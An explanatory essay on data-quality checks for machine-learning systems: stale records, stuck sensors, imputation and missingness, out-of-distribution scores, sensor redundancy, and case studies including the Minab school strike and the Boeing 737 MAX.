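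A company can estimate the rate by checking a sample. If it contacts 500 customers whose addresses are one year old and finds 90 wrong, the rate is −ln(410/500), or about 0.20. The sample must include people who are hard to reach, since those who have moved are less likely to answer. *A Procedure to Develop Metrics for Currency and Its Application in CRM* (Heinrich, Kaiser and Klier) sets out how to build such measures and applies one at a German mobile-phone provider. Many organisations lack the historical data this requires, so *A Fuzzy Metric for Currency* (2014) proposes expert estimates, which are easier to get but subjective.

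The exponential formula also assumes that the address was correct at the start and that old addresses are no more or less likely to change than new ones. The second assumption fails when customers' addresses decay at different rates. Suppose half the customers are students, whose addresses decay at 40% a year, and half are pensioners, whose addresses decay at 5%. After three years, 30% of the students' addresses and 86% of the pensioners' are still right, an average of 58%. Putting the average rate of 22.5% into the formula gives 51%, and both figures are much too high for a particular student.

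Checking whether a stored value is "still true" works better for an address than for a lactate level, which changes slightly all the time. For a measurement, the designer must first decide how large a change would matter. eCARTv5 uses a fixed 24-hour limit for lactate instead of either formula.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by mid-October 2026, so most of what follows comes from unnamed officials.

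Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the neighboring Revolutionary Guard base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

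An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The main database continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the entry. A "last reviewed" date would therefore have been misleading without a record of what the reviewers had checked and whether their findings had reached the entry.

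It is less clear what the old images showed. The Free Press Journal also cites a finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But it says images from 2018 showed painted buildings and a football field, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

Cohen reports in the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". If this account is right, the check worked, and the failure was the decision to bypass the warnings.

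In a report published in September, a UN fact-finding mission found that the US had failed to update its targeting intelligence or confirm that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also said the US had relied on poorly verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, so the old entry may not have been the only bad input. The US State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

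Some headlines overstate the evidence on AI. Central Command used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that investigators found an over-reliance on AI and that some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on its own to attack the school.

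Santoro (2026) argues in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed* that a person using the same database would have reached the same conclusion. He wrote this in June, before CNN reported in July that warnings had been bypassed. A person who saw those warnings and had time to act on them could have asked for a new image of the site.

### Stuck sensors and repeated values

A timestamp can show that a database entry is old, but not that a sensor is stuck, because a stuck sensor sends its old value with a new timestamp. The usual test for a stuck sensor counts consecutive identical readings and raises a warning when there are too many.

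The limit depends on how often a working sensor repeats itself. Suppose the ward has 20 monitors that each record heart rate once a minute, in whole beats, and that a reading equals the previous one 20% of the time. The monitors produce 28,800 readings a day. If repeats are independent of one another, a limit of *k* repeats in a row gives about

28,800 × 0.8 × 0.2^*k*

false alarms a day, where the 0.8 ensures that each run counts only once. A limit of five repeats gives about seven false alarms a day. A limit of ten gives one in about 14 months, though it also means that a frozen heart rate of 80 goes unnoticed for ten minutes. For a blood pressure taken every four hours, ten repeats would take 40 hours.

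Repeated readings are not really independent, because a patient's heart rate is steadier during sleep than while walking. To allow for this, engineers can study long recordings from sensors known to work and set the limit above the length of nearly all the runs of repeats they find.

A second test measures how much the readings vary over, say, half an hour. Most instruments produce a little random noise even when the quantity they measure is steady, so a spread far below the usual noise suggests a fault. This test can catch a broken sensor that flickers between 80 and 81, which the run test would miss. It works poorly on rounded data because rounding removes the noise, so a working thermometer that records whole degrees may give the same reading all day.

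A constant reading can be correct. A pacemaker can hold a patient's heart at 80 beats per minute for hours, and a working monitor will produce the same list of 80s as a frozen one. No test on those readings alone can tell the two apart, so staff need other information, such as a note that the patient has a pacemaker, a test signal sent through the monitor, or a pulse taken by hand. The warning should therefore read "heart rate unchanged for ten minutes" rather than "sensor faulty".

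Faults can also repeat a whole sequence. If a feed resends the last hour of heart rates with new timestamps, neighbouring values still differ, so the data pass both tests. A program can find the copy by comparing each block of 60 readings with earlier blocks, since two varying sequences of that length are very unlikely to match exactly by chance.

The same value repeated across patients suggests a different fault. If 3% of lactate results are exactly 1.0 in a normal week but 12% are this week, a program has probably started inserting 1.0 where results are missing.

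### How filled gaps hide missing data

Most models need a number in every field, so programs fill the gaps before the model runs. They may insert a fixed default, carry the last value forward, or use *imputation*, which estimates the missing value from other data. The patient at 18:00 has a heart rate of 130 and a pressure of 90. Suppose past patients with similar readings had an average lactate of 3.5.

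| Lactate used at 18:00 | Value | Probability returned |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 17% |
| Carried forward from 8:00 | 2.0 | 23% |
| Imputed from heart rate and pressure | 3.5 | 35% |
| True value, which nobody measured | 6.0 | 60% |

Imputation comes closest, but the result is still below the 50% at which the ward pages a doctor, because the imputed value is an average and this patient is sicker than average. In each case the model receives an ordinary number and uses it as a measurement. Later checks can also miss the gap. For example, a rule that lactate must be present will always pass if it runs after the program has filled in a value.

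The program should count the gaps before filling them and attach a *missingness flag* to each value, set to 1 if the program filled it in and 0 if it was measured. The flag must stay with the value through every later step. If a program averages four hourly readings, three of them filled in, the result needs a label such as "3 of 4 filled". A value carried forward also needs the time it was measured. If the log drops these labels, developers who train the next model on it will treat filled-in values as measurements.

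With the flag, the system can also work out whether the missing lactate result matters. At 18:00, the patient would reach the paging limit with a lactate of 5.0 or more, which is quite possible in someone this ill. At 8:00, when heart rate and blood pressure were normal, the lactate would have had to be 11.0. A missing result is therefore much more serious at 18:00, even though the flag is the same.

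A 2021 study found that a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine. Santoro blames incomplete data, saying that laboratory values and vital signs were often late or in fields the model could not read. The miss rate alone does not establish that cause, because a weak model can miss as many cases with complete data.

### When the reasons for missing data change

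Whether imputation works depends on why the value is missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a technician drops a tube. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend only on facts in the record, as when doctors order a lactate test for every patient with low blood pressure. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps still depend on the missing value after accounting for the record. This happens when a doctor orders the test because a patient's skin looks mottled, a sign of high lactate that nobody writes down. Ordinary imputation can then be biased, and analysts cannot rule this case out from the recorded data alone.

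Developers often give the model the missingness flag as an extra input, because the absence of a test can help predict the outcome. Suppose doctors on the ward test 200 of every 1,000 patients, and 30 of those 200 (15%) later deteriorate. Of the 800 they do not test, 16 (2%) deteriorate. A simple model whose only input is the flag learns to predict 15% for tested patients and 2% for the rest.

Then the testing changes, while the patients stay the same. In one case, a supply shortage leaves a random half of the usual 200 untested. In another, the hospital starts testing everyone.

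| Situation | Group | Patients | Deteriorations the model predicts | Actual deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | untested | 800 | 16 | 16 |
| Shortage | untested | 900 | 18 | 31 |
| Everyone tested | tested | 1,000 | 150 | 46 |

The shortage does most harm to the 100 patients who would normally have had a test. The model expects 2 of them to deteriorate, but 15 do. A model that also used heart rate, blood pressure and the lactate result would make smaller errors, though it could still underestimate the risk. Removing the flag would not solve the problem if the program filled the gaps with a normal lactate value, because those 100 patients would again look healthier than they are.

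The share of missing values is easy to monitor. Here the shortage raises it from 80% to 90%. With 1,000 patients, that rise is about eight times the standard deviation expected from chance. But the share would also rise in a month with more healthy patients, and then the model's low predictions for untested patients would still be right.

The record needs a reason for each missing value to tell these cases apart, such as "not ordered", "result pending", "sample clotted", "no supplies" or "link down". The model can then use "not ordered" as a sign of the doctor's judgement, and the system can treat "link down" as a fault to repair. The meaning of a code can change even when it is recorded correctly. If the hospital starts to test everyone, "not ordered" no longer means that a doctor thought the patient was well. It may mean the patient refused the test or somebody forgot it, and the model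 needs retraining before it uses the code again.

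## Recognising a single input unlike the training data

In the constructed example of an adult ward, the infant has a heart rate of 140, a systolic pressure of 85 and a lactate of 1.5. All three values are fresh, measured and within the schema's limits, and one infant among a thousand patients hardly changes a batch statistic. To flag the record, a system can compute an *out-of-distribution (OOD) score*, which rises as an input becomes less like the training data, and issue a warning when the score passes a cut-off. Some scores use only the input, while others use numbers the model computes while making its prediction.

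### Two blood pressures that do not fit together

Range checks test one field at a time, so they miss odd combinations of values. Suppose the ward's adult patients have an average systolic pressure of 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 15, and an average diastolic (lower) pressure of 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The two have a correlation of 0.8, so patients with a high systolic pressure usually have a high diastolic pressure too. One patient arrives with a pressure of 150/95 and another with 150/55. In standard deviations from the average, these readings are (2, 2) and (2, −2), so both pass a range check set at three standard deviations.

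The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the correlation. For a record *x*, a list of averages *μ* and a covariance matrix *Σ*, which holds the spread of each field and how strongly each pair of fields varies together, the squared distance is

*d*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

For two standardised fields *a* and *b* with correlation *r*, this becomes

*d*² = (*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

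The two patients then get very different results:

- 150/95: (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4
- 150/55: (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40

If the two pressures together follow a bell curve, 99% of records have a *d*² below 9.2, so the check flags only 150/55. If the check ignored the correlation, both patients would have a *d*² of 8 and pass. Somebody may have typed 55 instead of 95, but a leaking aortic valve can also cause a pressure of 150/55.

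The distance becomes less sensitive to a single bad value as the number of fields grows. If the 97 inputs of eCARTv5 were independent, normal records would have an average *d*² of 97, and the 99% cut-off would be 132. A value five standard deviations from its average would add 25 to the roughly 96 from the other fields. The total of 121 is below the cut-off, so the record would pass, although a range check on that field would have caught the bad value.

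### Scores from a classifier's outputs

Distances between raw values work poorly for photographs, because moving the camera slightly changes almost every pixel. Most OOD scores for images therefore use numbers from inside the classifier. A neural network turns an image into a list of *features*, combines them into one raw score *f* for each class, and rescales the raw scores into probabilities:

*p*(class *c*) = e^(*f* of class *c*) / sum over all classes of e^*f*

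The simplest out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the model's highest class probability, and a low value marks the input as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), after finding that correctly classified inputs tend to have a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD ones.

The *energy* score uses the raw scores before rescaling:

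energy = −ln(sum over all classes of e^*f*)

High energy counts as suspicious. The table compares the two for a classifier of cats and dogs. The idea of showing the classifier an aeroplane comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), but the table's numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Raw scores (cat, dog) | Highest class probability | Energy |
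|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 8, 2 | 99.8% | −8.0 |
| a cat and a dog together | 6, 6 | 50% | −6.7 |
| an aeroplane | 3, −3 | 99.8% | −3.0 |

Rescaling keeps only the gap between the raw scores, so the aeroplane gets the same top probability as the cat. By that measure, the photograph of both animals looks suspicious, though it contains nothing unfamiliar. An energy cut-off of −5 would sort all three correctly, but if the aeroplane produced raw scores of 8 and 2, it would pass both tests.

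Neither score suits the ward's model. It has only one raw score, *z*, which determines the probability, so the energy score adds no information. The highest class probability is 60% for the very ill patient at 18:00, 72% for the infant and almost 100% for the record with an impossible pressure of 16,070, so the impossible record appears most like the training data.

### Distance to the training examples

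A classifier's features can also take the place of the raw fields in the Mahalanobis formula. Developers compute the average features of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix for all classes. The score for a new image with features *h* is its squared distance to the nearest class average:

score = smallest value over all classes *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that this method works well only if each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud and the clouds have similar shapes, which may not be true of deep networks.

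*Nearest-neighbour* scores avoid that assumption. Developers store the features of the training examples and score a new input by its distance to the *k*-th closest one. For example, a hospital might train a model on maternity patients aged about 30 and geriatric patients aged about 80. A patient of 55 is exactly at the average age, so a Mahalanobis distance based on a single average is zero. The nearest training patient may be 15 years younger or older, and a nearest-neighbour score would reflect that gap.

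The choice of *k* matters if the training data contain errors. With *k* = 1, a new systolic pressure of 16,070 would match the same error in CHARTwatch's training records and look familiar. With *k* = 10, it would stand out unless the data held at least ten such errors. Fields also need standardising first, or a difference of 5 mmol/L in lactate will count no more than a difference of 5 beats per minute in heart rate.

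Nearest-neighbour methods must store and search a large set of examples, whereas a Mahalanobis score needs only the averages and one matrix. As a compromise, Yahiaoui's team propose grouping the training examples into clusters, recording the minimum and maximum of each feature in each cluster, and counting how many of a new input's features fall outside those limits.

### Why high density can be misleading

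A *density model* uses only the training data to estimate how probable each input is. Inputs with a low estimated probability should be unlike the training data. But Li and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Nalisnick and others from 2019, in which density models assigned higher probabilities to inputs unlike their training data than to inputs like it. *Trust The Typical* (2026) still describes this as a weakness of density models when inputs have many dimensions.

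Part of the explanation is that the most probable single record can be unlike any real one. In the earlier example of 97 independent standardised fields, density under a bell curve is highest when every field is exactly average, which gives a *d*² of 0. Real records almost always have a *d*² between 60 and 146, because each patient is unusual in some respects. If a faulty program replaced all 97 values with their averages, the record would have the highest possible density and would pass an ordinary Mahalanobis check. A second cut-off that flags any *d*² below 60 would catch it.

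These checks test whether an input is *typical* rather than whether it is probable. Li's team caution that "typical" can be defined in several ways, which can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

### Turning any score into a test

The cut-off of 9.2 relied on a bell curve, and there is no standard table of cut-offs for energy or nearest-neighbour scores. A *conformal p-value* solves both problems by comparing the new input's score with the scores of *n* good reference inputs:

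*p* = (1 + number of reference inputs that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 of 999 reference inputs score at least as high as the new one, *p* = 5/1,000 = 0.005. If the new input comes from the same source as the references, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so its chance of being among the top five is 5 in 1,000. This is true even if the scores don't follow a bell curve. A hospital that flags every input with a *p* of 0.01 or less will flag at most 1% of good inputs on average.

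The argument requires the new input and the references to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 1,000 inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from a single unchanging source meet this condition. References from the summer and a new patient from the flu season may not meet it, and 999 hourly readings from only 20 patients do not. The references must also be separate from the data used to fit the score, because training examples tend to get scores that make them look too familiar. If staff have removed strange but correct records from the references, good inputs will raise too many alarms. *ConfHit* (2026) points to extensions for shifted data. These extensions give more weight to reference inputs that resemble the new ones, so they need an estimate of how the two populations differ.

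Even when the condition holds, the 1% is an average over many possible sets of references. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that users with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. With 999 references and a limit of 0.01, the false-alarm rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of hospitals. With 99 references, one hospital in twenty would have a rate above 3%. The paper also gives adjusted *p*-values that keep the rate within the limit for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, though the adjustment can make the test less sensitive.

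Sharing one set of references also makes the *p*-values of different inputs depend on each other. Bates's team prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence, so a hospital can use it on a night's worth of records. Fisher's test, a common way to combine many *p*-values into one result for a batch, can raise too many false alarms. With three times as many new inputs as references, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

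A conformal *p*-value is not the probability that an input is good, and it does not guarantee any detection rate. A random score would also meet the 1% limit on false alarms, but it would flag only 1% of bad inputs.

### Which score works best

To test an OOD score, researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, then check how well the score separates familiar images from images of things for which the classifier has no class. They often report *FPR95*, the share of OOD images that pass when the cut-off lets 95% of familiar images pass. An FPR95 of 60% therefore means a detection rate of 40% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

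Recent results on hard tests are poor. Li's team examined 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Scores based on the networks' outputs, including highest class probability and energy, had an average detection rate below 40%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 scores on eight models, using out-of-distribution (OOD) images found inside ImageNet's own validation set. Every combination of score and model missed most of the OOD images. Variants of the Mahalanobis score did best on six of the eight models, but by small margins.

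An unfamiliar input is much harder to detect when it resembles the training data. A model trained only on chest X-rays might receive a holiday photograph or, more likely in a hospital, an X-ray showing a disease it has no class for. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studied models trained on a single domain. A Mahalanobis score computed from a separate "teacher" network detected 98.9% of images from other domains but only 18.8% of unfamiliar images from the same domain.

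In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores on networks trained on four collections of small images. They grouped the OOD images as near, middle or far by their similarity to the training images, and looked for the scores that no other score clearly beat.

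| Inputs to detect | Best scores on a convolutional network trained from scratch | Best scores on a fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| familiar images that the model gets wrong | class probabilities | class probabilities |
| near OOD images | energy, highest raw score | no single family |
| middle OOD images | closeness to class averages or boundaries, energy | error when rebuilding the features from a compressed version |
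| far OOD images | closeness to class averages, boundaries or training examples | the part of the features that a compressed version leaves out |

Rescaling the features to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance also had different effects on different datasets. On the small-image collections, it usually improved the score but rarely put it among the best. On ImageNet, the rescaled version was the single best score in 34% of comparisons, against 6% for the original. A team that picks a score from a published ranking may therefore pick the wrong one for its own model.

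Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well using only measurements of the trained network. When they moved from one type of convolutional network to another, their shortlist of scores came 55% to 80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single fixed score did. But on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Choosing the most accurate classifier doesn't help much either. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that even classifiers more than ten percentage points more accurate than others were not reliably better at detection.

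Some scores do badly because the benchmark is flawed. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a score that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The training data included memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the model, the same score reached 0.911. An audit of 24 standard pairs of data sets flagged only one, which was simply hard to separate, so this flaw seems uncommon. The work is a preprint by a single independent researcher.

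### Finding the runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested input checks on a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of the test images, under a strict rule for how closely the box it drew had to match the runway.

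The team tried three checks. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with the approach path they had designed the system for. The second measured the image's brightness, colour saturation, variety of pixel values and number of edges, and flagged values that were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third compared values inside the network with the ranges they had recorded for correct detections in training. The table shows the results converted to rates per 1,000 images.

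| Check | Mistakes flagged (of 202) | Correct results flagged (of 798) | Share of flags that fell on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| position and angle | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| image properties | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| network's internal numbers | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| all three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

The image check was hardly better than chance, since 21% of the images it flagged were mistakes, compared with 20% of images picked at random. Together, the three checks caught 97 mistakes, almost half the total, but also rejected 39% of the correct results. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 82 mistakes.

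The image check did much better at finding damaged images. When the team added light random noise, the network's error rate rose to 32%, and the image check caught every mistake. But it flagged 99.8% of the images, including nearly all of the 68% that the network still got right. The check on internal numbers caught only 39 of 319 mistakes per 1,000 noisy images. With the heaviest noise, it caught 47 of 816, perhaps because the noise disturbed the numbers the check used.

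Dario's team conclude that the checks reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. Their image check was deliberately simple and used none of the scores from the classifier benchmarks, so a better check may still be possible.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

The runway results show why detecting OOD inputs and detecting wrong predictions are separate tasks. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In those cases, even a perfect OOD check would reject the correct prediction and accept the wrong one. The exception is an input from a class the model does not have, such as the aeroplane, because any class the model predicts will be wrong.

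*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) points out that standard benchmarks count it as an error when a score flags any familiar image, even one the model has misclassified. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided this problem by comparing out-of-distribution images only with correctly classified familiar ones. They tested separately how well the scores detected misclassified images.

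Li and colleagues go further and argue that most OOD scores cannot determine whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. Scores based on its outputs measure only whether the choice between those classes is difficult, and scores based on its features measure only whether the features are unusual.

In one experiment, a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart did so with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Dogs largely share the features that separate cats from vehicles, and a Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In another experiment, networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

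To estimate how well any score could perform, Li's team trained a second classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, although a real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, this classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult collection. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the second classifier could only draw straight boundaries, and a curved one might do better. They also found that using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed for each kind of OOD image, so a developer who doesn't know what will arrive cannot choose them in advance.

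The same difficulty affects density models. Li's team consider familiar values that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar curve would treat 2 and −2 alike, because they are equally rare among familiar inputs. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the foreign curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as likely under the familiar curve.

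Training on examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, a common remedy, improved detection in most of the team's tests but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images. Another common remedy, adding a class for "anything else", helped only when the new OOD images resembled those in training.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers a second definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection: detecting inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise. Under that definition, a low class probability is relevant evidence, and developers should judge a score by the mistakes it catches. Dario's team instead reserve the term OOD for checks on the input alone, and treat scores from a model's features or outputs as ways to detect mistakes.

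Balachandran's results show that a faulty benchmark can make a reasonable score look useless. But on 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained on labelled out-of-distribution (OOD) examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and none of the scores that didn't use such examples matched it.

Li's team are right that a high OOD score does not establish where an input came from. The score can still be a useful warning if it catches enough mistakes, but a hospital has to measure this on its own model and patients. In the runway test, the network's internal numbers were a better guide to mistakes than the image properties on ordinary images, but a worse one on damaged images.

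### Tables and time series

Most of this evidence comes from images. Li's team also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on its own data set. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, scores based on its outputs detected fewer than 8% of examples from one unfamiliar data set and fewer than 5% from a second, where flagging examples at random would have worked as well.

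The formulas for Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and conformal *p*-values apply directly to tables, but the rankings of methods on image benchmarks may not. Many models for tables, such as decision trees, do not compute internal features as a neural network does. Checking the raw fields avoids part of Li's objection, because training has not discarded any of their information, but the check still cannot use facts that are not in the table.

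Suppose the adults on the ward have an average heart rate of 85 (standard deviation 15), an average systolic pressure of 125 (standard deviation 20) and an average lactate of 1.5 (standard deviation 1). With correlations ignored, the infant's *d*² is 13.4 + 4 + 0 = 17.4, above the 99% cut-off of 11.3 for three fields. The very ill adult at 18:00 has a *d*² of 9 + 3.1 + 20.3 = 32.3. The check flags both, but the infant gets the lower score and so appears more normal than the adult, although the model was built to find patients like the adult. A better score would not solve this, because an adult with a racing heart can have the same three readings as the infant.

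If a model is meant only for adults, adding the patient's age to the input lets a simple rule reject children. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the conditions a system is meant for from the conditions its model has learned. A Chinese road sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside them, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. Designers can write rules for the limits they know about, but they need out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to catch inputs that fall into gaps they don't know about.

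For time series, the check needs several readings at once. If consecutive heart rates have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier calculation applies unchanged, and a drop from two standard deviations above the average to two below gives a *d*² of 40. But a sensor frozen near the average produces pairs of readings with a *d*² close to 0, while the pairs from a working sensor have an average *d*² of 2. A check that flags only large distances will therefore miss the frozen sensor.

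Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a program that controls a simulated spacecraft landing, using nine kinds of disturbance. Several detectors did well when the team altered the readings directly or switched the system to a different pattern of behaviour. Delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands were hard to detect. A delayed reading is an ordinary value that arrives too late, so its distance from the training data can be small.

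## Checking one source against another, including when inputs are manipulated

A second source can reveal that a heart monitor has frozen, even when a score based on distance from the training data does not. On the constructed ward, the heart monitor reads the heart's electrical signal through chest electrodes, while a pulse oximeter measures the pulse by shining light through a finger. If the monitor shows 80 beats per minute and the oximeter shows 130, at least one of them is wrong. If both show 80 for hours, a pacemaker is a far more likely explanation than two frozen devices.

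### Two sensors, three sensors and a shared fault

In engineering, *redundancy* means using more sources than a task strictly needs. Suppose two sensors measure the pressure in the same pipe and read 101 and 140. The difference shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe. If a third sensor reads 99, the sensor reading 140 is probably faulty, because otherwise two sensors would have to have failed and happened to give nearly the same wrong value. The system can then use the middle reading, 101. The average, 113, would be a poor choice because it is far from all three readings.

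Working sensors rarely agree exactly, so the system needs a tolerance. If each sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. A tolerance of 5 would raise a false alarm in about 8% of comparisons. A tolerance of 8.5 would reduce this to about 0.3%, but it would miss most faults that shift a reading by 6.

Voting between three sensors works well if they fail independently. If each is wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. But suppose the sensors reading 99 and 101 connect to the pipe through the same narrow tube, which is blocked, and the true pressure is 140. The vote then rejects the only correct reading. If such a blockage is present 0.2% of the time, the vote fails about 0.23% of the time, nearly eight times as often. Adding more sensors to the same tube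 would make the wrong majority larger.

The shared fault can also be in software. Hodge and colleagues' list of causes of shifted inputs includes a module that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. Three accurate thermometers connected through that module would produce matching but wrong readings. Designers therefore try to use sources that differ in their physical principle, power supply, software and maintenance. Complete independence is hard to achieve. For example, a patient's shivering can disturb both the heart monitor and the oximeter, even though they work in different ways.

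### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle was high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run until the end of the recording. The flight-control software MCAS was using the left sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The US aviation regulator, the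 FAA (2020), found that in both accidents the crews could not manage the effects of a single failed angle-of-attack sensor.

The aircraft's flight recorder stored both angles, so the data needed to detect the fault were on board, but MCAS did not compare them. The 737 MAX also had an "AOA DISAGREE" warning, meant to tell pilots when the sensors differed. According to the FAA, Boeing intended the warning to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

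A low rate of sensor failure was weak protection, because one failure could start a long series of dangerous MCAS commands. Boeing thought one sensor was enough partly because it had counted 25 false or unexplained stall warnings, most of them caused by failures of this type of sensor, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s over 17 years. It also assumed that pilots would quickly correct an unwanted movement of the tail. On that basis it classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major" rather than "hazardous", and the lower class did not require a second sensor. But MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots released the switch they used to correct it, and Boeing's simulator tests did not include repeated activations caused by a false angle.

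Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor as one of nine factors that contributed to the crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The FAA listed seven safety issues, including the single sensor, the repeated commands, their excessive strength and the maintenance of the sensors.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors' readings and stops MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A difference of 21 degrees would have been nearly four times that limit. The software also lets MCAS activate only once each time the angle becomes high, and the disagreement warning now works on every aircraft.

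When two sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't reveal which one has failed, but the system can simply stop using MCAS. The FAA explains that this is possible because MCAS is there to keep the controls feeling heavy enough in conditions outside normal flight, such as near a stall. A function that the aircraft needed at every moment would require a way to identify the good sensor.

### Comparing an observation with a forecast

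A prediction can serve as the second source. Weather services start each new forecast from an estimate of current conditions, which they make by combining new observations with a short forecast from a few hours earlier. Before using an observation, they check it against that short forecast.

Suppose the forecast for a weather station is 10 °C and its thermometer reads 16 °C. The observation has a typical error of 1 degree and the forecast one of 1.5 degrees, both expressed as standard deviations. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

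scaled difference = 6 / √(1² + 1.5²) = 6 / 1.8 = 3.3 standard deviations

Leaving out the forecast's error would give a scaled difference of 6 and make the thermometer look far more suspect than it is. The observation's error also includes any mismatch between the thermometer's location and the area the forecast describes. An accurate thermometer in a cold valley, for example, may still differ from the average temperature of that area.

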